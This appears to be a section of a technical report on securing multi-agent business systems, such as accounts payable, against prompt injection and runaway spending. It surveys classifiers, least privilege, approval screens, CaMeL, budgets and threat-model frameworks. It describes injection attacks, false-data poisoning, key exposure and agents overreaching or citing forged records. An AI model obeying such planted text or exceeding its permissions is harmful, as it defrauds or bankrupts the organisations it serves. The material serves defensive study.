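Several of the large bills came from keys and agents with more access than their jobs required. The tyre shop's map key also worked for Gemini, and METR's agent could read the key it used to call its model. Excess access does the same damage when an agent follows planted text. A company can try to make the model ignore such text, but it also needs limits that still work when the model follows it.

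### Ranking instructions and flagging planted text

Developers train models to rank instructions by source. The model receives conflicting instructions, such as a user's request for a summary and a web page telling it to send an email, and earns a reward for following the higher-ranked one. Tool results rank lowest, so the model should ignore an instruction printed on an invoice. The ranking works only if the surrounding program correctly labels the source of each text, and OpenClaw failed to do this for group chats.

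This training works well against familiar attacks. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran 935 standard injections from AgentDojo, a public benchmark, against GPT-5.2 with no added defence, and 0.2% succeeded. In the DTap tests, attacks that had already worked on a similar model succeeded against GPT-5.2 at least 35% of the time. The two sets of tests also used different tasks, but the gap is still a reason not to rely on results from well-known attacks.

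An injection classifier is a separate, usually small, model that reads incoming text and flags passages that look like planted instructions. Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2 flagged only 326 of the same 935 injections. Classifiers that do better on known attacks can still fail on new wording. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences with a fixed attack and then with attacks that another model revised after learning whether earlier attempts had worked.

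| Defence | What it does | Fixed attack | Revised attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Flags injected text | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | Flags injected text | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Removes injected instructions | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | Restricts tool calls to the user's task and looks for conflicting instructions | 2.6% | 6.4% |

*Attack success rates against GPT-4o mini, from Ma and colleagues. Revised attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time with no defence.*

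With PIGuard or ProtectAI, agents also completed a quarter to a half fewer ordinary tasks, because these defences removed harmless text that the agents needed. GPT-4o mini is an old model, and newer models resist familiar attacks better on their own. The fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so a low attack success rate with a defence in place may be due more to the model than to the defence.

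*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that adaptive attackers defeated all twelve defences tested. Training and classifiers are still worth having because they reduce the number of hostile invoices that succeed, but they are a poor last line of defence where a single success can empty a bank account.

### Fewer permissions for each agent

Least privilege means giving each agent only the tools and data its job requires, and enforcing that limit in software outside the model. The six-agent tests by Paul and Nandy showed that a list of permitted tools is not enough on its own, because an agent can still do harm with the tools on the list.

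Limiting a tool's inputs restricts a misled agent further. Progent, a research system, checks each call against rules about which tools an agent may use and with what inputs, and derives the rules from the user's request. In tests by Ma and colleagues, revised attacks against GPT-4o mini succeeded 7.7% of the time with Progent, and task success fell by at most seven percentage points on any model. This is a much better trade-off between security and task success than the classifiers offered. In accounts payable, a similar rule would let the payment agent draft a transfer only for an order that the checking agent had approved, up to the amount of that order.

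A permission can also expire during a run. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives the example of an agent that looks up its owner's account number and then summarises an email. If the agent can also fetch web pages, an instruction in the email can make it send out the account number as part of a web address. The task never requires a web page, so the program around the model can withdraw the web-fetching tool before the agent opens the email.

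Dongol used a proof checker to show that planted text cannot leak anything the task would not disclose anyway if, by the time the first outside text arrives, the program has withdrawn every tool an injection could call, and it never restores them. If the program withdraws the tools later, the agent can act on what it has read before it loses them. The proof assumes a plan fixed in advance and injections that each trigger a single call. It covers only data leaks from one agent, so it does not rule out a misdirected payment. The method also does not suit tasks that need those tools later, since an agent that must answer an email after reading it cannot give up its mail tool.

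Agents should not have access to secret keys. An August 2026 article in SC Media, sponsored by the security company Sophos, recommends keeping the key in a separate program that adds it to the agent's requests. An agent built this way could not have given its key away as METR's did. However, if a misled agent writes the whole request, it could still address it to an attacker, and the program would attach the key. The article therefore recommends a design in which the agent chooses only a named operation and its inputs, and the separate program sets the address.

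That program can also enforce an allow-list of the only addresses to which data may go. The list needs upkeep, as the expired domain in the Salesforce case showed, and data can still escape if an approved service forwards it elsewhere, as one did in EchoLeak. An allow-list also does not stop an agent from sending approved recipients data they should not see.

### Asking a person

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that human approval could miss. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the totals to an outside auditor. A planted note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look correct, so a person who sees only the request has no reason to refuse.

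Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, who each judged twelve requests. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact tool inputs as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
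| Also the user's instructions and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The further gain from the combined statement may be due to chance, as only 20 reviewers saw each screen. Even with the best screen, reviewers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests in a session that lasted about 20 minutes and in which half the requests were unsafe. A clerk who sees one fraudulent invoice among thousands of honest ones will probably be less alert.

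People also stop reading prompts they see all day, a problem known as approval fatigue. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) traces 105 of the 290 problem reports it examined partly to user review. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompts did not explain what the action would do.

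Setting rules in advance may not solve this, because one experiment suggests that people avoid committing to a firm "allow" or "never". In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules.

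Those rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to about 11. But the group blocked 20 percentage points less of the unwanted activity than people who were asked to approve every action, and about 15 points less than an automated reviewer. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead. The agent in this study overreached without an attacker, so the results concern people's judgement more than injection. They still suggest that a company should set the important limits centrally instead of leaving each clerk to choose them.

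Human approval is also safer when it covers an exact action. In one of Dongol's examples, a user approves the next use of an email tool, and planted text makes the agent use that approval to send private data before it sends the intended reply. Approving the exact message prevents this. Meta's Rule of Two falls back on human approval for the riskiest agents, so it protects the bank better if the drafting tool accepts only the amount and account that the clerk saw.

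The facts on the approval screen must come from a source other than the agent's own explanation. Choi and colleagues planted false information that three coding agents took for reliable records, such as a comment that seemed to come from a project's maintainer. The agents asked for permission before acting, but they cited the forged record as justification, which made the request look reasonable.

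A second model can judge calls in place of a person, but the best locally run judge that Ge tested wrongly blocked roughly 10% to 20% of harmless calls. Using two judges in sequence lowered this to between 1.9% and 6.7% and still caught about 92% of malicious calls. Even at 1.9%, about two in three blocked calls would be harmless if one call in a hundred were malicious.

### Six ways to build a more limited agent

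Permissions and approvals still let the model choose the agent's next action. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes removing that choice once the agent has read outside text, so that the text cannot trigger any harmful action, however the model interprets it. The paper describes six designs that follow this principle to different degrees.

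| Design | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives the results | Nothing, unless it is in the user's request |
| Plan, then execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads outside text | Change the inputs to those calls, such as the wording of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Change the answer about its own document |
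| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads outside text but has no tools | Change what the reading model returns |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a program that calls the tools and the reading model | Change the values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The program removes text, such as the user's prompt, once the model no longer needs it | Influence the steps before its removal |

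The map-reduce design suits tasks such as picking out the invoices from a set of files and emailing them to the accounts department. A separate model checks whether each file is an invoice, and another part of the system sends the emails. A malicious file can get itself misclassified as an invoice, but the attacker could also have got a file through to accounts by attaching a real invoice.

None of these designs makes a general-purpose assistant safe, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that any design could with current models. They recommend building agents for specific jobs, usually with several of the designs combined.

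### An invoice in CaMeL

Willison proposed the dual-model pattern in 2023. A "quarantined" model reads outside text and turns it into values. A "privileged" model plans from the user's request alone and refers to those values by name, without seeing their contents. Ordinary code fills in the contents when a tool needs them. Instructions planted in outside text can't reach the privileged model, but they can make the quarantined model return an attacker's address, which the privileged model then uses without seeing it.

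CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) adds a defence against such false values. The planner writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, and an interpreter runs it. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and the people who may read it (*CaMeLoT*, 2026), then checks these tags against security policies before every tool call (*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, 2025).

Suppose the manufacturer rebuilds its accounts-payable system this way, and the clerk asks it to process the fraudster's invoice, which lists the changed bank account. This time the invoice also contains an instruction to email the manufacturer's price list to an outside address.

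1. The planner receives the clerk's request and the tool descriptions, and writes the program. It has not received a word of the invoice.
2. The program fetches the email, and the interpreter tags the text as coming from an outside sender.
3. The reading model extracts the supplier's name, order number, amount and account number. It might obey the planted order, but it has no tool that sends mail. Every value that it returns keeps the outside tag.
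4. The program makes one company query to confirm that the supplier is still trading. It then fetches the purchase order and compares the amounts in ordinary code.
5. The program looks up the supplier's account in the register, and the interpreter tags that number as coming from there.
6. Before the program drafts the transfer, the interpreter applies the manufacturer's policy that a destination account must come from the register. The register's number passes, and the number printed on the invoice would fail.

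| Part of the run | Can the invoice change it? |
|---|---|
| Name, order number, amount and account that the reading model returns | Yes |
| Which planned branch runs, such as drafting a transfer or referring the case to the clerk | Yes, by supplying values that match or don't match |
| The possible steps, including the number of company queries | No |
| Destination of the money | Only by naming another supplier in the register |
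| Emailing the price list | No, because the program has no such step |

The fixed program keeps an attacker from changing the agent's steps, but the payment's destination is protected by the policy, which someone at the manufacturer has to write. If the planner had written a program that pays the account on the invoice, and no policy forbade it, the fraudster would receive the money even though the agent followed its plan.

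Running CaMeL in each of the five agents would not be enough either. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, gave each of three agents its own CaMeL program and asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. An instruction planted in the database passed safely through the first two agents as data. The orchestrator then put the summary into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

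The multi-CaMeL defence splits every request between agents into an instruction and a set of values. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool, and values keep their tags when they pass between agents. In accounts payable, the payment agent would receive the mail reader's notes only as tagged values.

### Security gained and work lost

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested both versions on AgentDojo's tasks, which they divided among several agents. They ran 949 attacks per model in each setting with no policies in place, so the results reflect only the protection of the steps.

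| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

*Attack success rates.*

In a second benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, with no attacker, using CaMeL in each agent lowered task success by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the two strongest models. The multi-agent version lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two. Agents also needed an exact description of each tool's output, because the planner has to write code to handle results it never receives.

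On these figures, a company using the strongest models would lose 13 points of task success to stop attacks that almost never worked. But the attacks were fixed, so GPT-5.5's score of zero does not show that it would resist an attacker who adapts. Ma and colleagues used revised attacks and found CaMeL the most effective of their ten defences overall, but it also reduced ordinary task success the most on four of five models. Accounts payable may lose less than these averages, because most invoices need the same few steps and engineers can test one program thoroughly.

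ROPE is a related defence that reduces performance less. It lets a sensitive input through only if its value traces back to the user. In the same tests, it lowered performance by at most seven points, and attacks succeeded no more than 11% of the time on any type of task. *AutoDojo* and ROPE have the same lead author, so an independent test would be useful.

Companies cannot yet buy most of this ready-made. According to SC Media, as of August 2026 no mainstream agent product, including Claude Code, GitHub's Copilot agent and Google's Gemini CLI, had adopted CaMeL or the dual-model pattern. A company that wants either design has to build it, perhaps from the code that Peters-Gill and colleagues released.

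### False facts

Separating instructions from data does little against a document containing false information. Choi and colleagues measured this with 108 attacks in which the planted text contained false data that the agent mistook for reliable information, such as the sender of a message, but no instructions. GPT-5.2, which had resisted nearly all of the ordinary injections, was wrong about half the time.

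| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 49.1% |
| Classifier on incoming text | 50.0% |
| Model that checks whether actions fit the user's request | 45.4% |
| Fixed plan | 40.7% |
| Dual model, without tags or policies | 25.0% |
| Progent | 22.2% |
| CaMeL with strict tracking | 0.0% |

The classifier detected none of the 108 attacks because they contained no instruction to find. The model that checked actions against the request had the same difficulty, because the agent was still doing the user's task. Strict tracking in CaMeL stopped every attack but reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 86.5% to 36.5%. A less strict setting let 23.1% of attacks through, which Choi and colleagues attribute mainly to a bug that lost the tags on extracted values.

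Tags record where a value came from, not whether it is true. For an existing supplier, the system can take the account number from the register. A new supplier has no entry, so its first account number has to come from the supplier, and a policy that rejects all outside values would block payments to all new suppliers. Someone has to confirm the account number through another channel, such as by calling a phone number that did not come from the invoice. Someone also has to check that a real supplier delivered the goods it billed for, unless the system can read the warehouse's receipts.

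### Tasks that resist a fixed plan

A fixed plan also works only for tasks that can be planned in advance. Most of the failures that Peters-Gill and colleagues saw under CaMeL arose because the planner had committed to a plan before any data arrived. An ordinary agent can call another tool when it finds something unexpected, but a CaMeL agent can follow only the branches in its program. Some agents also asked for data on one machine or period, received data on a similar one, and carried on because the program did not check for the substitution.

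The tasks that fixed plans handle worst are also the easiest to attack when no fixed plan is used. Ma and colleagues sorted requests by how much the user leaves to outside content. Some requests specify the action and all its details, such as changing an address to one the user types in. Others specify the action but leave details to a document, such as paying the bill in a certain file. The most open requests leave the action itself to the document, such as doing everything on an online to-do list. With no defence, the fixed attack succeeded against GPT-4o mini 87.5% of the time on the most open requests, and 63.9% and 43.3% of the time on the other two kinds.

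Progent and DRIFT kept the attack success rate at 11% or less even on the most open-ended requests, largely because they often limited the agent to reading. This restriction is safe, but it leaves much of the requested work undone.

Ordinary invoices belong to the middle group, because the clerk names the action and the invoice supplies the details. A disputed invoice is closer to the to-do list. The supplier's letter may mention a credit note, a second delivery or a change of ownership, and each calls for a different search. The manufacturer could have the program stop and show the clerk the letter. The clerk would then make a new request, such as a search for one credit note, and the planner would write a new program from the clerk's words instead of the supplier's.

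## Limiting what a run can spend

A fixed program like CaMeL's also sets how many paid queries a run can make. An agent that handles a disputed invoice needs more freedom, so the company has to limit that agent's spending another way.

### Alerts, rate limits and per-call caps

A billing alert reaches people only after the company has spent the money. According to OpenAI's *Spend limits*, requests continue after an alert goes out. An agent like the one that spent about $50,000 in under an hour can finish spending before anyone reads the alert.

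Request-rate limits do not stop slow spending. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, customers on the lowest standard tier can send Claude Opus 5.5 up to 4,000 requests per minute. A hostile tool that prompts one call every ten seconds stays far below that limit. At that pace, the illustrative hundred-call session would take less than 17 minutes and cost $41.20 at that model's prices without caching.

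Limits on tokens per minute are also generous, partly because Anthropic doesn't count cached input towards them. On the highest standard tier, a company whose agents read four fifths of their input from the cache could spend about $88 a minute on Claude Opus 5.5, or more than $5,000 an hour, without exceeding any of these limits.

A cap on the length of each answer does not limit the number of calls, and a cap on calls still leaves the total cost variable, because the hundredth call of the illustrative session costs about 50 times as much as the first. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) tested several controls on an agent stuck in a retry loop, each with a budget of about half a cent. Step limits in three toolkits let spending reach as much as 1,395% of the budget with an Anthropic model. Two other controls tracked dollars but checked only after each call, so they allowed one call too many. Khan's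 own control estimated the cost before each call, blocked any call the budget could not cover, and never overspent.

Khan also collected 63 confirmed cases of unexpected agent costs from public reports on 21 open-source projects. The largest loss was about $2,150. Khan searched specifically for such failures, so the collection shows that they recur but not how common they are.

The check also has to be outside the model. A hostile tool's results look like progress on the task, so the model may continue, and it is hard to predict when it will stop. Zhang and colleagues ran one of their attacks 11 times on Llama 3.3 70B. At least six sessions added no input beyond the first call, while another processed more than 2,400 times the input of its first call.

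### Four limits in the host

Zhang and colleagues designed four limits for the host, the program around the model. The host checks them after a tool returns a result and before sending the longer context to the model. The researchers tested three settings.

| Limit | What it restricts | Strict | Moderate | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Input tokens per session | 20,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 |
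| | Input tokens in one call | 8,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Growth | Tokens added from one call to the next | 5,000, or 2 times the first call | 10,000, or 3 times the first call | 50,000, or 10 times the first call |
| Tool use | Consecutive rounds of tool calls | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| | Tool calls per round | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| | Tool calls per session | 10 | 15 | 30 |
| Cost | Total token cost of the session | $0.05 | $0.10 | $0.50 |

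The growth limit combines two tests. If p₁ is the number of input tokens in the first call and Δp is the increase from one call to the next, the moderate setting stops the session when

Δp > 10,000, or (Δp / p₁ > 3 and Δp > 2,000)

The second test catches sessions that start small and grow quickly. Its 2,000-token minimum keeps a short, harmless result from triggering it. If the first call has more than about 3,300 tokens, only the 10,000-token test matters. An average web page of 2,500 tokens would then pass, and a research paper of 125,000 tokens would end the session.

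The cost limit adds up the cost of input and output tokens at list prices. It does not include tool fees, so the manufacturer would have to add $1 for every company query. The limit also cannot interrupt a call in progress. One call to GPT-6 Astra with the longest possible input and answer costs $15.62, so a company still needs a cap on each call.

The moderate thresholds suit the short sessions in the study better than ordinary business use. At the illustrative price of $3 per million input tokens, the hundred-call session would have cost $0.08 after four calls, and the $0.10 cost limit would end it after the fifth, at $0.12. An ordinary invoice uses $0.42 in tokens and would pass the limit while the second of the five agents was working. Zhang and colleagues advise companies to set their own thresholds.

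### Tests of the four limits

The researchers replayed 41 recorded attacks, and the limits stopped every one at all three settings. The growth limit usually acted first. When the researchers tested one attack from each of the six strategies without it, five cost 4 to 15 times as much before another limit stopped them.

A recorded attack cannot adapt to a defence, whereas a real attacker who noticed that sessions ended at the second call could send shorter results. Zhang and colleagues therefore constructed seven sequences, most of them designed to stay below the growth limit, and calculated these offline too. The most expensive cost $0.105 before a limit stopped it. Of 25 live attack sessions, the limits stopped 23 before the next model call, and the provider's own size limit stopped the other two.

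The moderate growth limit stopped 2 of 1,050 harmless runs. The 1,050 runs averaged only about three rounds each, so the low rate may not hold for longer tasks. The fixed limit on tool use stopped all 60 harmless workflows of 8 to 12 steps at the sixth round.

The researchers then changed the tool-use limit to restrict consecutive rounds only when the stored results were also growing. It no longer interrupted any of the 60 workflows, though the $0.10 cost limit still ended seven of them early. Together, the limits still stopped all 41 recorded attacks.

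### Budgets that grow with progress

Zhang and colleagues raised the agent's budget from $0.10 to $0.13 and then to $0.16 as it passed set milestones. The host checked each milestone itself and ignored claims of progress in model or tool output.

They ran 24 tasks under this budget and again under a fixed $0.10 cap, using Mistral Small 4 with the other three limits switched off.

| Result | Fixed $0.10 cap | Budget that grows with progress |
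|---|---|---|
| Tasks finished correctly | 13 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| Tasks the cap cut off | 9 | 0 |
| Tool failures | 2 | 2 |
| Average cost | $0.099 | $0.113 |

The test did not include a fixed cap of $0.16, so it does not separate the benefit of verifying progress from the benefit of a larger budget. It also had no attacker. The main argument for verification is that a hostile tool can report false progress but cannot easily make the host's own check succeed. In accounts payable, the host could release money when the purchase-order database returns a matching order, but not when the research agent reports a promising lead.

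Caching also affected how many tasks finished under the fixed cap. Only 4 of 12 finished when the fixed-cap run came first, but 9 of 12 finished when it came second, by which time the provider had probably cached more of the text. A cap close to the normal cost can therefore stop legitimate work after a cache miss, and the operator of an outside tool can cause a miss by responding slowly.

### Shortening the history

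A host can also reduce the cost of each later call by removing old tool results. Zhang and colleagues compared keeping, deleting and compressing these results, and favoured compression, which required no extra model call.

Compression typically saved only about a hundredth of a cent per session, because the sessions were short and the models cheap. It matters more in long sessions and against tools that pad their results, since it removes the padding before the company pays for it again. It does not stop a tool from triggering another call, so the other limits are still necessary.

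### Budgets for many agents and many runs

A cap on each run does not limit total spending. If every incoming email starts a run with a $0.50 cap, an attacker who sends 2,000 emails can still cost the company up to $1,000. Anthropic's *Session budgets*, for example, describes a budget on an automated deployment that applies separately to each session the deployment starts. The company therefore also needs a daily or monthly limit on the whole workflow.

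The same problem occurs inside a run when each agent has its own budget. In the earlier fan-out example, three levels of five branches produced 156 agent runs, which could spend $78 in total if each had a $0.50 cap. Docker's *Budget*, which documents spending controls for its agent software, gives this problem as the reason that agents under one budget name share a single allowance.

A shared budget lets one misled agent use up money that the others need. *Concordat* (2026), a toolkit for building agents, divides the budget instead. When an agent hands work to another, it gives up part of its own allowance, so the two cannot spend the same money twice. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent could increase its own allowance by giving another agent a negative one. The next version fixed this.

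Suppose the manufacturer allows $5 to process an invoice that normally costs $1.42 to process, and limits the research agent to $3 of that budget. A hostile company profile could then use up the research agent's $3, but not the money reserved for comparing the invoice with the purchase order.

*Agent libOS* (2026), a system for running agents, charges each expense to the agent that incurred it and to every agent above it. A small limit on one agent and a larger limit on the whole run can therefore apply to the same call.

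The budget must also include model-based safety checks, because they are metered too and hostile text can slow them down, as *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed.

### Reserving money before a call

Agents that work at the same time can overspend a shared budget even if each one checks it first. Suppose $0.40 remains and two agents each want to make a $0.30 call. If both check the balance before either call starts, both find enough money and together they spend $0.60.

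The host can prevent this race by reserving the most a call could cost before sending it, then returning any unused amount to the budget. Khan reproduced the race with agents that shared an unprotected budget, and they overspent in all 30 trials. Three versions that handled the budget correctly never overspent. One of them used an ordinary counter that only one agent could update at a time, so companies don't need special software to prevent the race.

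Reservations can block work the budget could have covered, because the host has to reserve an estimate of the highest possible cost. Khan's default method reserved four to six times the actual cost. Counting tokens exactly brought the estimate close to the actual cost but added about one to two seconds per call. Khan also warns that some reasoning models produce hidden tokens beyond the answer limit the company sets, so a reservation based on that limit can be too small.

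If the outcome of a call is unclear, *Agent libOS* charges the full reservation unless it has a better measurement. This is safer because a call that times out may still be billed.

*MeterRouter* (2026) describes a system that limits the length of the next answer to what the remaining budget can pay for. At Gemini 4 Neon's prices, an agent with $0.10 left and 20,000 tokens of input would spend $0.06 on the input. The remaining $0.04 pays for about 2,700 output tokens, so the host would cap the answer at that length. The system also rules out models that the budget cannot pay for, and it makes no call if it cannot afford any model at the start.

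### Limits by sender

Limits on each sender stop one outsider from using the whole budget. Several products already apply similar limits to a company's own users. Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway spend limits* describes daily, weekly and monthly caps for individual developers. In AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action*, a gateway limits each user's requests, tokens and connection time. AWS uses all three because a retry loop increases requests, long reasoning increases tokens, and a slow research session may mainly hold a connection open.

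AWS applies those limits per second or per minute, so an agent that spends slowly can stay under them. Its gateway can also keep a running total for the session and block the next purchase once the total reaches a threshold, as AWS's *Temporal policies* explains. The manufacturer could use such a rule to stop the research agent after five company queries, however slowly it makes them.

A supplier is not a user of the manufacturer's system, so the mail program has to record the sender when an invoice starts a run. Limiting spending by sender address is not enough, because an attacker can use many addresses. A better design would give each registered supplier its own daily limit and have all unknown senders share one small budget. Once that budget ran out, a clerk would handle further invoices from unknown senders.

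### Records of who caused the cost

These limits work only if every charge is labelled with the run it belongs to. LiteLLM is a gateway that passes requests to many model providers. According to LiteLLM's *Agent Iteration Budgets*, a company can require an identifying label on every model or tool call an agent makes, and the gateway rejects calls without one. The gateway uses these labels to limit the number of calls and the cost per session.

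Cost records from cloud providers usually identify the account that made a call. AWS, for example, extended its tools for dividing model costs among users, teams and projects (*Amazon Bedrock expands IAM principal cost allocation to the bedrock-mantle endpoint*, 2026). The manufacturer would also need to record the supplier, document and tools involved in each call. It could then compare the average cost of processing an invoice before and after it installed a tool, which might reveal a small, steady increase like the one in the LeechHijack experiments.

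### Hard caps from providers

Companies cannot expect tools to limit spending for them. Zhang and colleagues scanned 3,830 public repositories of MCP server and connection software for signs of the four kinds of limit. Only 71 (1.9%) had any, and none had all four. The scan searched for patterns in code, so it may have missed some safeguards. It also covered tool servers, but the researchers argue that the host should enforce the limits, so hosts may do better than these figures suggest.

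Model providers have recently added more hard caps. *Google shipped hard monthly spend caps for AI agents* (Baker, 2026) counts five new or restored spending controls from major providers between June and August 2026. OpenAI removed hard caps from its API earlier in the year and restored them on 22 July. Users noticed the removal in *Per project and per organization spending limits buttons missing*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, and one had relied on the caps to stop faulty code. Companies should check occasionally that a cap still works.

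The table compares the main caps as the providers describe them, including those in Google's *Billing* for the Gemini API and Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* for cloud services.

| Service | What the cap covers | What happens at the cap | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's hosted agents | One session, including all its agents | The session pauses, and the company can resume it | Each agent may finish one more model call |
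| Claude API | One month, for an organisation or workspace | Requests fail until the next month or until the company gets a higher limit | A limit on the default workspace may miss hosted agent sessions |
| OpenAI API | One month, for an organisation or project | Requests fail until the next month or until the company raises the limit | Spending can slightly exceed the cap |
| Gemini API | One month, for a project or billing account | At the account cap, service pauses for every linked project | Billing data can be about ten minutes late, and agent sessions may overrun |
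| Google Cloud | One month, for one service in one project | Service pauses until someone lifts the cap | One cap cannot cover several projects or services |

Small gaps in a spending limit can be expensive when agents spend quickly. At the accounting agent's rate of $50,000 an hour, a ten-minute delay would cost more than $8,000. Anthropic allows each agent one more call after a session reaches its cap, so the possible overrun grows with the number of agents. If 25 agents were each processing a 125,000-token paper at that point, those calls would add about $9.40 at the illustrative price.

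OpenAI's monthly spending limit only triggers alerts unless the customer turns on enforcement. Anthropic sets monthly caps of $500, $1,000 and $200,000 for its three standard tiers, but customers with custom contracts have no automatic monthly cap. Customers can also set their own lower limits.

Each provider can limit only the spending it measures. Anthropic's session budget includes model tokens, web searches and running time, but not the manufacturer's $1 company queries. If the agents use models from two providers, neither provider's cap covers the other's charges. The manufacturer therefore needs its own total of spending across all providers.

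### When a cap becomes an outage

A hard spending cap stops legitimate work along with the attack. Zhang and colleagues point out that an attacker can use up a task's budget before the agent finishes, which turns an attack on spending into a loss of service. OpenAI warns that hard limits can interrupt customers' live systems. Under Google's account cap, heavy spending in one test project can stop every other linked project until the next month.

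Suppose the manufacturer sets a monthly cap of $4,000 and processes 2,000 invoices a month at $1.42 each, for a total of $2,840. Nine hostile invoices costing $130 each would exhaust the remaining $1,160, and accounts payable would stop before the end of the month.

With an additional cap of $5 per run, the attacker would need 232 invoices. If all unknown senders also shared a limit of $20 a day, their invoices could add at most $600 in a 30-day month, which could not trigger the monthly cap alone. An attacker could still use up the $20 each morning and delay payments to honest new suppliers until a clerk reviewed them, but that is much easier to deal with than a department that cannot pay anyone.

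When a run reaches its budget, Anthropic's hosted sessions pause and keep their history, so a person can inspect a suspicious run and raise its budget if the work is legitimate. Docker's software ends the run instead. Neither undoes actions the agent has already taken. The manufacturer should therefore check that enough money remains before the payment agent starts, and should send unfinished invoices to the clerk with a list of completed steps. Otherwise a second run could draft the same transfer again.

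## Building the threat model

A team can know every attack and control described so far and still overlook the one that matters most in its own system. Security frameworks reduce that risk by giving the team categories of threats to work through. They differ in how well they cover planted text and attacks on spending.

### Five frameworks, two attacks

STRIDE, which Microsoft engineers devised in 1999, names six kinds of harm: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering (altering data), repudiation (denying an action that no record can prove), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining powers one should not have). A team considers all six for each program, data store and arrow in its data-flow diagram.

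According to *MCPThreatHive* (2026), which presents a system for tracking threats to MCP, STRIDE assumes software that behaves predictably. STRIDE describes concrete actions, such as opening a file, and has no natural place for text that changes a model's reasoning. Its six categories still work for sorting threats a team has already found, and an earlier catalogue sorts all 38 of its MCP threats into them.

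The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, designed MAESTRO for systems of agents. It divides a system into seven layers: the models, the data, the agent software, the infrastructure, monitoring, security and compliance, and the wider environment of other agents. A team looks for threats within each layer and for attacks that pass between layers. *MCPThreatHive* lists as a limitation that MAESTRO works at the level of system design and does not detect threats automatically, but this matters little while a team is still drawing its diagram.

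MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, arranged by the attacker's aim. It is a good source of test cases. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) criticises it for relying on documented attacks, covering interactions between agents incompletely, and prescribing no controls. Cisco was promoting its own framework, but a catalogue of documented attacks will tend to underrate unconfirmed ones, such as a planted document that causes a large bill.

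In December 2025, OWASP (2025) released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, with input from more than 100 researchers and companies. The ten risks are goal hijacking, tool misuse, abuse of identity and privilege, compromised components, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory, insecure messages between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust, and rogue agents. None of their names mentions spending. In *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026) illustrates the exploitation of people's trust with a supplier payment. A poisoned memory entry influences an agent's policy check, the agent reports that it has verified the policy requirements, and a finance operator approves a fraudulent transfer.

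The agentic list also introduced "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains as giving an agent only the autonomy its task requires. This goes a little further than least privilege. The research agent needs permission to use the company-information service, but not the freedom to decide how many queries to buy.

OWASP's older list, the Top 10 for LLM Applications, treats the model as one component of an application. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that the newest edition distinguishes that list from the agentic list, which treats the model as an actor, and that OWASP considers neither list complete without the other.

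| Framework | Invoice with a false bank account | Invoice that leads to a hundred paid queries |
|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Spoofing; elevation of privilege | Denial of service, although the service keeps running |
| MAESTRO | Data layer, then agent software | Agent software, with no layer for cost |
| MITRE ATLAS | Indirect prompt injection, if the invoice contains instructions | Cost harvesting |
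| OWASP agentic list | Poisoned memory; exploitation of people's trust | Tool misuse |
| OWASP LLM list, 2026 | Misinformation; prompt injection, if it contains instructions | Unbounded consumption |

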